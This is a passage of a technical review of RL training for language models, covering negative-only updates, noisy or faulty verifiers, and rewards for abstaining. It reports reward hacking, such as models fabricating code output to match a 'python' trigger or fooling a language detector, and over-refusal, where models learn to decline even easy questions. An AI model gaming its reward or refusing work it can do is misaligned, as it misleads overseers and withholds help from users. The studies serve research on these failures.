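The two kinds of training should have the same effect on average. The probabilities of right and wrong outputs add up to one, so making right outputs more likely makes wrong outputs less likely, and vice versa. In the example, the model samples "42" 25% of the time, and the reward then raises the logit of "42" by 0.75 units. The other 75% of the time, the penalty raises it by 0.25 units. On average, the reward and the penalty each raise the logit by about 0.19 units per sample.

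The difference must therefore come from the individual samples and from details of the optimization. On a problem that the model always solves, positive-only training keeps pushing the model towards whichever solutions it samples. These updates average out to zero, but *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that such random updates lower entropy in expectation. Negative-only training makes no update on such a problem.

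On a problem that the model always fails, negative-only training makes the random pushes. The same paper tested this by giving every sample a score of −1. Penalties on common outputs tended to raise entropy, but penalties on rare ones lowered it sharply, and the expected change was still a decrease. In the table, the penalty on "52" causes such a drop.

If this is the main reason, negative-only training should work best on a model that already solves most of its training problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 63% on MATH before training, is such a model. Zhu and colleagues likewise limit their recommendation to models with strong prior knowledge.

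The last row of the table shows their compromise, which gives right answers +0.1 and wrong answers −1. It tied for the best pass@1 on MATH and kept most of the accuracy at 256 attempts. Group normalization would turn these scores back into ordinary GRPO advantages, so the method works only without it.

### Where negative-only training falls short

Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell noticeably when negative-only training continued for hundreds of updates. The weighted version did not have this problem, so even a small reward for right answers seems to keep training stable. Their experiments covered only Qwen models.

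*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports less favourable results. Training on only right or only wrong answers damaged reasoning, and the damage grew with further training. Negative-only training matched DAPO at 32 attempts on a Qwen maths model, but the paper concludes that this benefit is limited to certain models. Its results do support the finding that negative updates preserve entropy. They also show that negative updates lead to longer responses and positive updates to shorter ones.

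### An explicit penalty for wrong answers

In *GRPO-LEAD*, Zhang and Zuo (2025) kept both kinds of update but changed the score for a wrong answer from 0 to −1. A right answer scored about 1, slightly more if it was short for its group and slightly less if it was long. They reasoned that if wrong answers score 0, a model near its length limit loses nothing by guessing. With −1, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of about 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above about 50%.

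This threshold matters only if the model can score 0, for example by declining to answer. In *GRPO-LEAD*, every output that is not correct scores −1, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right still has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

The penalty did change the strength of the length reward. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, a right answer one standard deviation shorter than average gets 0.10 more reward than a right answer one standard deviation longer. With wrong answers at 0, group normalization turns this into a difference of 0.20 in advantage. With wrong answers at −1, the standard deviation of the rewards doubles, so the difference in advantage is only 0.10 and the pressure to be brief is half as strong.

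The results fit this reading. On a 7-billion-parameter model, adding the penalty raised accuracy from 45.8% to 47.0% on AIME 2024 and from 32.5% to 34.5% on AIME 2025. Average length rose by about 15%, from 5,323 to 6,104 tokens on the 2024 problems. Zhang and Zuo attribute the extra length to the model being more careful, but a weaker length reward could also have caused it. A run with wrong answers scored 0 and the length reward halved would distinguish the two explanations.

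### Which wrong answers teach the most

*GRPO-LEAD* also penalizes errors more on easy problems than on hard ones. Zhang and Zuo argue that a model should get easy problems right. GRPO already does this to some extent. A wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 if the other seven outputs in its group are right, and −0.38 if only one of them is. *GRPO-LEAD* multiplies these by about 1.50 and 0.64, which makes the first penalty about 16 times as large as the second. The same formula gives right answers to hard problems more weight, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

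*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) instead puts more weight on hard problems, including those where every output is wrong. In one of its schemes, a wrong answer always has an advantage of −1, and a right answer has an advantage of (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of outputs in the group that are right. If one output in 16 is right, its advantage is +15.

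They trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from an accuracy of 2.5%. The schemes that favoured hard problems reached about 80%, while GRPO and RLOO levelled off at around 74%. So did a scheme that weighted all problems equally, although it gave hard problems more weight than GRPO does. On models that had already learned from examples how to reason, the choice of scheme made no clear difference.

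The gain can't be credited to wrong answers alone, because rare right answers also received much larger updates. Still, the result suggests that groups with no right answer may be useful when a model starts with very low accuracy.

### When the penalty lands on the wrong output

All of this assumes that the verifier is accurate. A false negative is a right answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Either error also changes the advantages of the other answers in the group.

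In a group of eight outputs, four right and four wrong, the correct advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If the verifier rejects one of the right answers, that answer gets −0.77 and the other three right answers get +1.29. If the verifier instead accepts one of the wrong answers, that answer and the four right ones get +0.77, and the other three wrong answers get −1.29.

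Suppose the verifier randomly rejects a fraction f of right answers and accepts a fraction g of wrong ones, regardless of what else those outputs contain. A right answer then scores 1 − f on average and a wrong one scores g, so the gap between them is 1 − f − g. With both rates at 20%, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Right answers still score higher on average, so the errors weaken the signal without changing which policy is best.

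### Random errors in a programming task

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by deliberately corrupting rewards. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises, each with three unit tests. The reward was the fraction of tests passed, or −0.25 if the response had no code block (a penalty ratio of 0.25). They then scored the model on 90 other exercises using uncorrupted tests.

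In the main experiment, they flipped every test result for all 16 outputs to a prompt with a set probability, drawing afresh each time the prompt came up. These are the average scores late in training, over three to six runs:

| Groups with flipped results | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

At 20%, the observed loss is less than one point, though the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

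Swapping right and wrong for a whole group of outputs seems to do less harm than mislabeling individual outputs. A group swap reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged, as long as no output has a format penalty. If 20% of groups are swapped, the average advantage still has the correct sign and 60% of its correct size. Individual errors also mix up the ranking of outputs within a group. At a 10% error rate, the best scores were 0.85 to 0.86 with individual errors and 0.89 with group errors, although most of these settings had only two runs.

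### A grid that can't separate the two errors

Plesner and colleagues also varied false negatives and false positives separately. The table gives the best score of each run.

| False-negative rate | False positives 5% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
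| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

Plesner and colleagues show that the grid can't be used to determine which error is worse. For each group, the program decided at random whether to turn every passed test into a failure and, independently, whether to turn every failed test into a pass. If only one of these happened, all outputs got the same score and the model learned nothing about correctness from that group. If both happened, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of any of these outcomes.

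Differences between mirrored cells, such as 15% with 50% and 50% with 15%, therefore show how much the results vary by chance. They reach 0.026, more than most of the differences in the upper left of the grid. The drop to 0.781 in the last corner is well outside that range.

With both rates at 50%, the test results carry no information on average, yet the best score is far above the untrained model's 0.487. The format penalty may explain this, because the noise did not affect it. A response without a code block scored −0.25, while any response with one scored at least 0, even after a flip.

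When only one of the two decisions happens, every response with code gets the same score, so scores within the group differ only between responses with code and those without it. Group normalization scales up that difference, however small the penalty. If each decision happens 50% of the time, half of all groups are of this kind, so training regularly rewards the model for writing a code block.

Early in training, many responses ran out of tokens before giving an answer, so learning to give one in time could by itself raise the score considerably. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate gains in formatting from gains in programming using their records. Part of the apparent tolerance to noise may therefore come from a noise-free format penalty.

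They also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. They did only one run with each judge, but the pattern doesn't look like random noise.

### Systematic errors

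In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can check these answers exactly, they could add precise faults to the verifier and still measure true accuracy.

Some faults rejected right answers that used a common layout for formulas, written with the marker "\[", or right answers that lacked it. Others accepted any answer within 10% of the correct value, or any response that contained a chosen word. After 500 updates, accuracy on new problems was as follows:

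| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers with "\[" | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without "\[" | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts responses with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
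| Accepts responses with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors and systematic false negatives delay training but have little effect on final performance. That fits the Qwen results well. For OLMo, two of the four settings with these errors were still 9 to 13 points short at the end of training, so the delay can be long enough to matter in practice.

Even an extreme fault of this type did not stop the models from learning. One verifier rejected every right answer written in English, and at first nearly all of the right answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can get around such a rule only if it has another way to write the right answer. If the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the rewards give the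 model nothing to learn from in that subject.

False positives caused lasting damage. Training plateaued both with the verifier that allowed a 10% tolerance and with the one that accepted the word "Certainly". Within about 50 updates, the tolerant verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, so all outputs for a prompt got the same score and their advantages were zero, which left no training signal to improve the model.

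Rewarding the word "python" led to collapse. The models wrote Python-like code and made up its output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution, because the word goes with code in the text they had learned from. The reward therefore trained a way of answering that was almost always wrong.

### Why a harmless word differs from a harmful one

To predict which triggers do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They compute each output's advantage with a perfect verifier, then average over the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means these outputs are right more often than the others for the same prompt.

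They measured this before training for many three-word phrases, then trained OLMo once for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing it. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
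| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A phrase associated with good solutions spreads along with them and then levels off. If a phrase is associated with bad solutions, it is more dangerous when it is common. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with bad solutions but only half as common, and it disappeared before the model could exploit it.

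The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the training outcome. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of wrong answers that a tolerant verifier accepted, by accepting errors on only one side of the correct value. This verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now favoured answers that were consistently too high or too low.

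These results also explain why Plesner and colleagues saw so little damage. They drew new errors for each group, so the model could not make a favourable error more likely by changing what it wrote. A systematic error depends on a feature of the output, and training can make that feature more common. The effect weakened when Egashira and colleagues made the "python" rule apply only some of the time. At 80%, the rule severely delayed training but did not cause a complete collapse, and at 50% the models no longer exploited it.

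Labeling errors can also push the weights in the same direction without any obvious trigger. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studied training that uses the model's own majority answer in place of the reference. Many of these labels were wrong, but the errors on different problems pushed the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out. According to the paper, the harm should be greater where many problems share one misconception or the same problems come up repeatedly.

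### Finding and correcting accepted errors

A false positive is hard to notice during training because the reward curve looks normal. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the data observed during training is in general not enough to detect accepted errors. Detecting them requires an outside source of truth, such as an audit of a sample of outputs. They used such audits to add a correction to the update, which reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers even when the audits covered only part of the outputs.

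Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, using a perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it for one update in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required it for every second update. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and provided no learning signal, so the models learned only from the perfect verifier.

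### Verifiers that are better at rejecting than accepting

Many cheap checks make errors in only one direction. A program that fails a unit test is wrong, assuming the test itself is right, but a program that passes two tests may still fail a third. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this for several kinds of check. These are the figures for outputs of Qwen3-4B before training:

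| Benchmark and check | Rejected outputs that are wrong | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Share of wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, a few public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO, a few public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic, format and basic constraints | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench, the model checking its own work | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

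Ordinary GRPO would reward all the accepted outputs, including the wrong ones. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) updates the model only on rejected outputs. For each of these it minimizes

(2/β) · log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

where π is the output's current probability and π_ref its probability under the starting model. The push against the output begins at full strength and weakens as the output becomes rarer. At the β of 0.1 that Xu and colleagues use, it falls to half once the whole output is about 59,000 times less likely than at the start. That sounds extreme, but for a response of 1,000 tokens it means lowering each token's probability by about 1%.

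NOPO then multiplies the push by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If it accepted 12 of 16 outputs, each rejected one gets a weight of 0.75. If it accepted none, the weight is zero, because the model has produced no better output to receive the freed probability. When accepted outputs score 1 and rejected ones score 0, Dr. GRPO gives each rejected output an advantage equal to the negative of this weight. NOPO is thus close to Dr. GRPO with the rewards for accepted outputs removed.

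NOPO drops groups with no accepted output, whereas Heckel and colleagues recommend keeping them. The two settings differ because NOPO never reinforces a right answer, so nothing guides its updates in such a group. In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, keeping these groups and weighting all groups equally lowered the average pass@16 over five benchmarks from 52.1% to 49.4%. GRPO scored 48.3%.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, in percent:

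| Training | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@16 | CodeContests pass@512 | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| +0.1 for accepted, −1 for rejected | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

These models were trained and tested on the same problems, although training used only the checks that take little compute. Memorizing those problems does not fully explain the gain, because training on CodeContests with NOPO also raised the average score on three other programming benchmarks from 23.7% to 29.5%. With GRPO, the average was 23.3%.

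NOPO depends on a check that catches enough errors. On OlympiadBench, where the model rejected only about a tenth of its own wrong answers, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with the smaller model and lost by 0.5 with the larger one. Long runs can also go wrong, as they did for Zhu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues limited training to 150 updates and, for methods that rely mainly on negative updates, kept the last model saved before entropy began to grow out of control.

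With a single attempt, GRPO scores 10 points higher than NOPO on CodeContests and 4 points higher on LiveCodeBench, even though some of the programs it rewarded were wrong. With eight attempts, NOPO scores higher on both benchmarks. To benefit from that, a user needs a way to pick the right program from many, and the easy-to-run checks that make NOPO attractive can only partly do this.

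## Penalizing wrong answers when the model may decline to answer

In most of the runs described so far, declining to answer scored no more than a wrong answer, so the model lost nothing by guessing. If "I don't know" scores more than a wrong answer, declining can score higher on average than guessing for some questions, and the exact scores determine which ones.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. (This λ has nothing to do with the PPO setting of the same name.) If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

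p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

The expected score is above 0 when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), a threshold known as Chow's rule. The threshold is 0.50 when λ is 1 and 0.82 when λ is 4.5. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.4 in the first case and −0.65 in the second, so the best policy answers in the first case and declines in the second. When λ is 0, the threshold is also 0, so every guess is worth making.

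The threshold also depends on the score for declining. If that score is c instead of 0, the threshold becomes (λ + c)/(1 + λ), which is the gap between c and the score for a wrong answer, divided by the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers. When λ is 1, the threshold is 0.25 if c is −0.5 and 0.75 if c is 0.5.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and grading models with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for any other response rewards confident guessing over saying "I don't know". They recommend penalizing errors, giving abstentions zero or partial credit, and stating the scoring rule in advance.

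### Three scores instead of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared the two kinds of scoring directly. They used GRPO to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other raised the score for declining to 0, so λ was 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it could also read retrieved documents:

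| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Two scores | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three scores | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Adding the third score halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by about 4 points. The model also declined mostly when it should have. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it declined 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with two scores was wrong nearly every time.

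Under GRPO, an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever the group's mean score is below 0. When λ is 1, this happens if the group has more wrong answers than right ones. A group with at least one right answer can therefore encourage abstention, although Wei and colleagues describe such groups as discouraging it. For example, in a group with one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, the mean is −0.5 and each abstention has an advantage of +0.71.

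They also varied the score for declining. With a score of −0.5, the model declined 15.4% of the questions and got 26.9% wrong. With 0.5, it declined 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong. They prefer a score of 0 because it gave the highest share of right answers minus wrong ones. But that measure also counts declining as 0. If it counted declining as half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would beat the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The choice therefore depends on how much users value an honest "I don't know."

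### A sweep on medical exam questions

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found a much sharper response to the score for declining. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on MedMCQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four options plus "I don't know". A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. The table adds the threshold that each score for declining implies. All other figures are percentages of the test questions.

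| Score for declining | Threshold | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite declined | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

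At −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so even a blind guess is as good as declining. Neither model declined any questions.

Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it attempted, so answering everything gives a higher expected reward than abstaining at a threshold of 37.5% but not at 50%. Its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% between those two settings. Qwen was right on 71% of its attempts, which is above every threshold in the table, and its abstention rate rose more gradually.

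Granite did well under its own scoring rule by declining 78% of the questions, since its right answers minus its wrong ones rose from −4 to +9 points. When the reward for declining is 0.3, a model that declines everything scores 0.30 per question, while the more selective policy learned with a reward of 0 would have scored 0.32. This difference of 0.02 gives training little incentive to produce the selective policy instead of one that declines everything.

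The threshold did not always predict the outcome. In another set of runs, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite to say "I don't know" on questions it had got wrong. After reinforcement learning, it declined only 4% to 8% of the medical questions at every score from −0.5 to 0.1. Each result comes from about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points could be sampling error, but the gap between 7% and 78% at a score of 0 is far too large for that.

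Reinforcement learning can also only reinforce declining if the model already declines sometimes. On open-ended maths problems, Granite declined 0.03% of the time before training, so only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning alone, the rate was zero. When the model was first fine-tuned on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and then trained by reinforcement learning with a score of −0.5 for declining, it declined 39% of the problems.

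### Early collapse into abstention

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, describe how three-score training can go wrong in its first steps. They trained two models on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, and compared several rewards:

| Reward | Llama right | Llama wrong | Llama declined | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
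| 1 for right, 0 for the rest | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Their method | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Early in training, most groups from which the model can learn about abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, every abstention has a positive advantage as long as it scores higher than a wrong answer. Abstention therefore becomes more common before the model has had much chance to find right answers. In a run with a batch size of 64, Llama soon declined every question. All outputs in every group then had the same score, so the reward could no longer change the model.

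Gao and colleagues propose scoring abstention according to the rest of the group. If at least one output is right, declining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, declining scores +1. In a group without right answers, however, +1 and 0 are equivalent after group normalization, so the new reward only changes groups that contain a right answer. This may explain why it made little difference when used alone. Llama then got 36.0% right and declined 50.0%, close to the ordinary three-score result.

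Most of the improvement came from the training schedule. In the first stage, half of the questions used a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so groups without a right answer produced no update. The second stage used the new reward for all questions. When the first stage used the 1-or-0 reward for all questions, the model stopped declining to answer. The second stage could not restore this behavior because the model no longer produced any examples of it to reinforce.

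Whether the new method is better depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues use a reliability score that penalizes a model for declining too often, and their method does better on it with both models. On right answers minus wrong ones, it scores higher than three-score training with Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower with Qwen (2.1 to 6.8), so declining many questions under three-score training helped Qwen on this measure.

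### An abstention reward that varies with difficulty

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstention more gradually. For each group, it calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers that are right, and uses 1 − 2p̂ as the adjustment. The adjustment is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

They first used this value as the score for declining, but that also changed the advantages of the other outputs. On a hard question, a higher score for abstentions raises the group's mean, which weakens the push towards the rare right answer. They therefore kept the three ordinary scores and added the adjustment to the abstentions' advantages after normalization. In the earlier group, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is 1/6 and the adjustment is 0.67:

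| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary three scores | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| Adjustment used as the score | +1.54 | −0.77 | +1.15 |
| Adjustment added to the advantage | +2.12 | −0.71 | +1.37 |

Pan and colleagues argue that a fixed score of 0 for declining treats all questions as equally difficult. But difficulty already affects the choice between answering and declining, because the expected score of an answer is 2p̂ − 1. Replacing 0 with 1 − 2p̂ doubles the difference in expected score between the two options and leaves the threshold for answering at 50%.

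The measured benefit is small. Using the adjustment as the score gave an average accuracy of 66.31%, against 67.07% for ordinary three-score training. Adding it to the advantage instead gave better abstention decisions than ordinary three-score training on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost the same average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from a single run of 20 steps. Both measures collapsed when the adjustment was 0.3 times as large, although training worked with no adjustment and with the full adjustment, which suggests that the results vary a lot by chance.

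### When declining is always safe

A reward can also make abstaining the best response to every question. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs and gave it a positive reward for declining. By the end of the run, the model declined almost every time. Before training, about 62% of its outputs were incorrect programs, so declining was a more reliable way to earn a reward than attempting a program.

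In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if it contained no statement that contradicted retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore scored as much as a right answer, so the model had to be 100% sure of an answer for its expected reward to match that of declining. Yet after training, Qwen3-8B declined only 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of questions, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

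Under this reward, only wrong answers are worse than declining. If the model always answers a question correctly, every output scores 1, so the reward does not favour declining. The KL anchor also favours the responses that the model gave before training. In an ablation, Chen and colleagues found that a β of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative responses, while 0.003 prevented this. They also stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which limited the time the model had to exploit the reward.

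### How the reward and the anchor fade together

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can end up declining even questions it answers reliably. In the paper's setup, the first token is a choice between answering and declining. Let P be the probability of answering and v its log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Training changes v, and a small change in v changes P by P(1 − P) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when P is 50%, about 0.01 when P is 1%, and 0.0001 when P is 0.01%.

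The expected score is P times m, where m = (1 + λ)q − λ and q is the chance that an answer would be right. The reward therefore pushes v with a strength of P(1 − P)·m. The KL anchor pulls v back towards its starting value v₀, but the slope of the KL contains the same factor. Together they give

P(1 − P) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

As P approaches zero, the push from the reward and the pull from the anchor both disappear.

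Suppose λ is 4.5, β is 0.001, and the model starts by answering 88% of the time. For a question it has a 25% chance of answering correctly, m is −3.125. When P has fallen to 1%, the anchor's term in the brackets is 0.0066, about 470 times smaller than the reward's. Declining every question would add 2.1 to the KL, which at this β is a penalty of 0.002 points. The anchor is therefore far too weak to prevent the collapse.

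Declining is the right response to that question, but the model doesn't learn a separate v for each question. Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. The easy questions have an m of +0.725, so they push towards answering. But when each kind is weighted by its share of the training questions, the hard ones push the shared part of v down with a strength of 2.5, while the easy ones push it up with a strength of only 0.145. P therefore falls for both kinds, and its fall also weakens the push that could restore answers to the easy questions.

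### Why the reward curve looks healthy

In this example, the mean reward is about −2.36 if the model answers every question and 0 if it declines them all. The reward curve therefore rises throughout the model's collapse into declining everything, and levels off near zero. The maximum mean reward is only slightly higher, at 0.145, which the model would reach by answering the easy questions and declining the rest.

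The same factor determines the shape of the curve. When P is small, v falls at a rate proportional to P. P then falls at a rate proportional to P², so it shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. The mean reward is P times a negative number, so it approaches zero at the same rate, and each halving of its distance from zero takes about twice as long as the one before.

The plateau may eventually end, because training slowly teaches the model to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. The few answers it still gives are then increasingly to easy questions, and once their average score is positive, the push on the shared part reverses. Che and colleagues show that this reversal can take extremely long if the signal that separates the questions has a limited range, because the time required grows exponentially with the separation needed.

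In the models they analyse, the collapse occurs only if three conditions hold. Answering every question must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited signal that controls whether to answer, and the model must be able to decline during training. The first condition holds whenever average accuracy on the training questions is below the answering threshold.

Whether the answer rate stays above a minimum also depends on the kind of anchor. A penalty on changes to the weights keeps it there because the penalty does not fade as P falls. A KL penalty averaged over the starting model's outputs, instead of the current policy's, also works because it grows without limit as answers disappear. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, doesn't help because its effect also fades as P falls.

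### Group normalization can replace the penalty

Group normalization adds a separate problem once answers are rare. Most groups then contain no answers, and most of the others contain exactly one. As with a single small penalty in a group of right answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the one score that differs. In a group of G outputs, the answer's advantage is

+√(G − 1) if it is right, and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong

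In a group of eight, this value is ±2.65 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 4.5. The effective λ is always 1, so the average push is proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the chance of being right, and it changes direction at q = 0.5.

If the penalty λ is 4.5, the designer wants the model to answer only when it has at least an 82% chance of being right. A question on which it has a 70% chance should therefore go unanswered. When the model often answers such a question, group normalization discourages answering, because many groups contain several answers and the size of the penalty matters. Once answers become rare, the size of the penalty stops mattering and group normalization encourages answering. The two effects balance at an answer rate of roughly 1/G, where G is the group size, so the group size determines how often the model answers such questions.

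Che and colleagues confirmed this in a simplified test in which they kept a language model fixed and trained only a four-parameter rule for choosing between answering and declining. Once answers were rare, the push under group normalization was the same for every λ they tried.

The collapse would still happen if training dropped the groups in which the model declines every time and sampled replacements, as *DAPO* does. If the probability P that the model answers is 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight outputs contain no answer. Replacing these groups makes each update larger but requires proportionally more samples, so the average change per sampled output stays the same.

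### The collapse in language models

The proofs cover simplified policies, not ordinary language models, in which answers and refusals share most of their weights, so Che and colleagues also trained all of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used a leave-one-out baseline, which rules out group normalization as the cause. The threshold was 0.82. The model's accuracy was between 15% and 35% on 80% of the training questions, and at least 90% on the other 20%.

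They then tested the model on 500 other easy questions. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and to at most 0.00002 by update 8,000. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer these questions.

A control experiment set the reward advantages for the hard training questions to zero and kept everything else the same, including the KL anchor. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL anchor's gradient was below 10⁻⁹, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

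A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates, although its median answer probability started at only about 0.56. The answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates, then recovered between updates 6,310 and 7,943. The median rose to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still declined many easy questions. The late recovery fits the theory, but one run can't show how the delay depends on model size.

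These experiments isolate the mechanism well, but under conditions chosen to produce it. Che and colleagues built the training mix so that answering every question would lose points, and they restricted the first token to two choices. They did not test models that decline in their own words, as models did in the earlier experiments on open-ended questions.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Wei and colleagues used a λ of 1, so their threshold was 50% instead of 82%. At that setting, group normalization's change to rare answers has no effect, because the effective λ was already 1. Before training, their Llama model was also right on 53% of the CRAG questions it attempted, just above the threshold, so answering everything probably did not lose points on average.

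Other runs with scores of +1, 0 and −1 broadly fit this explanation:

| Model and questions | Right among attempts before training | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, medical exams | 71% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | 53% | 24% |
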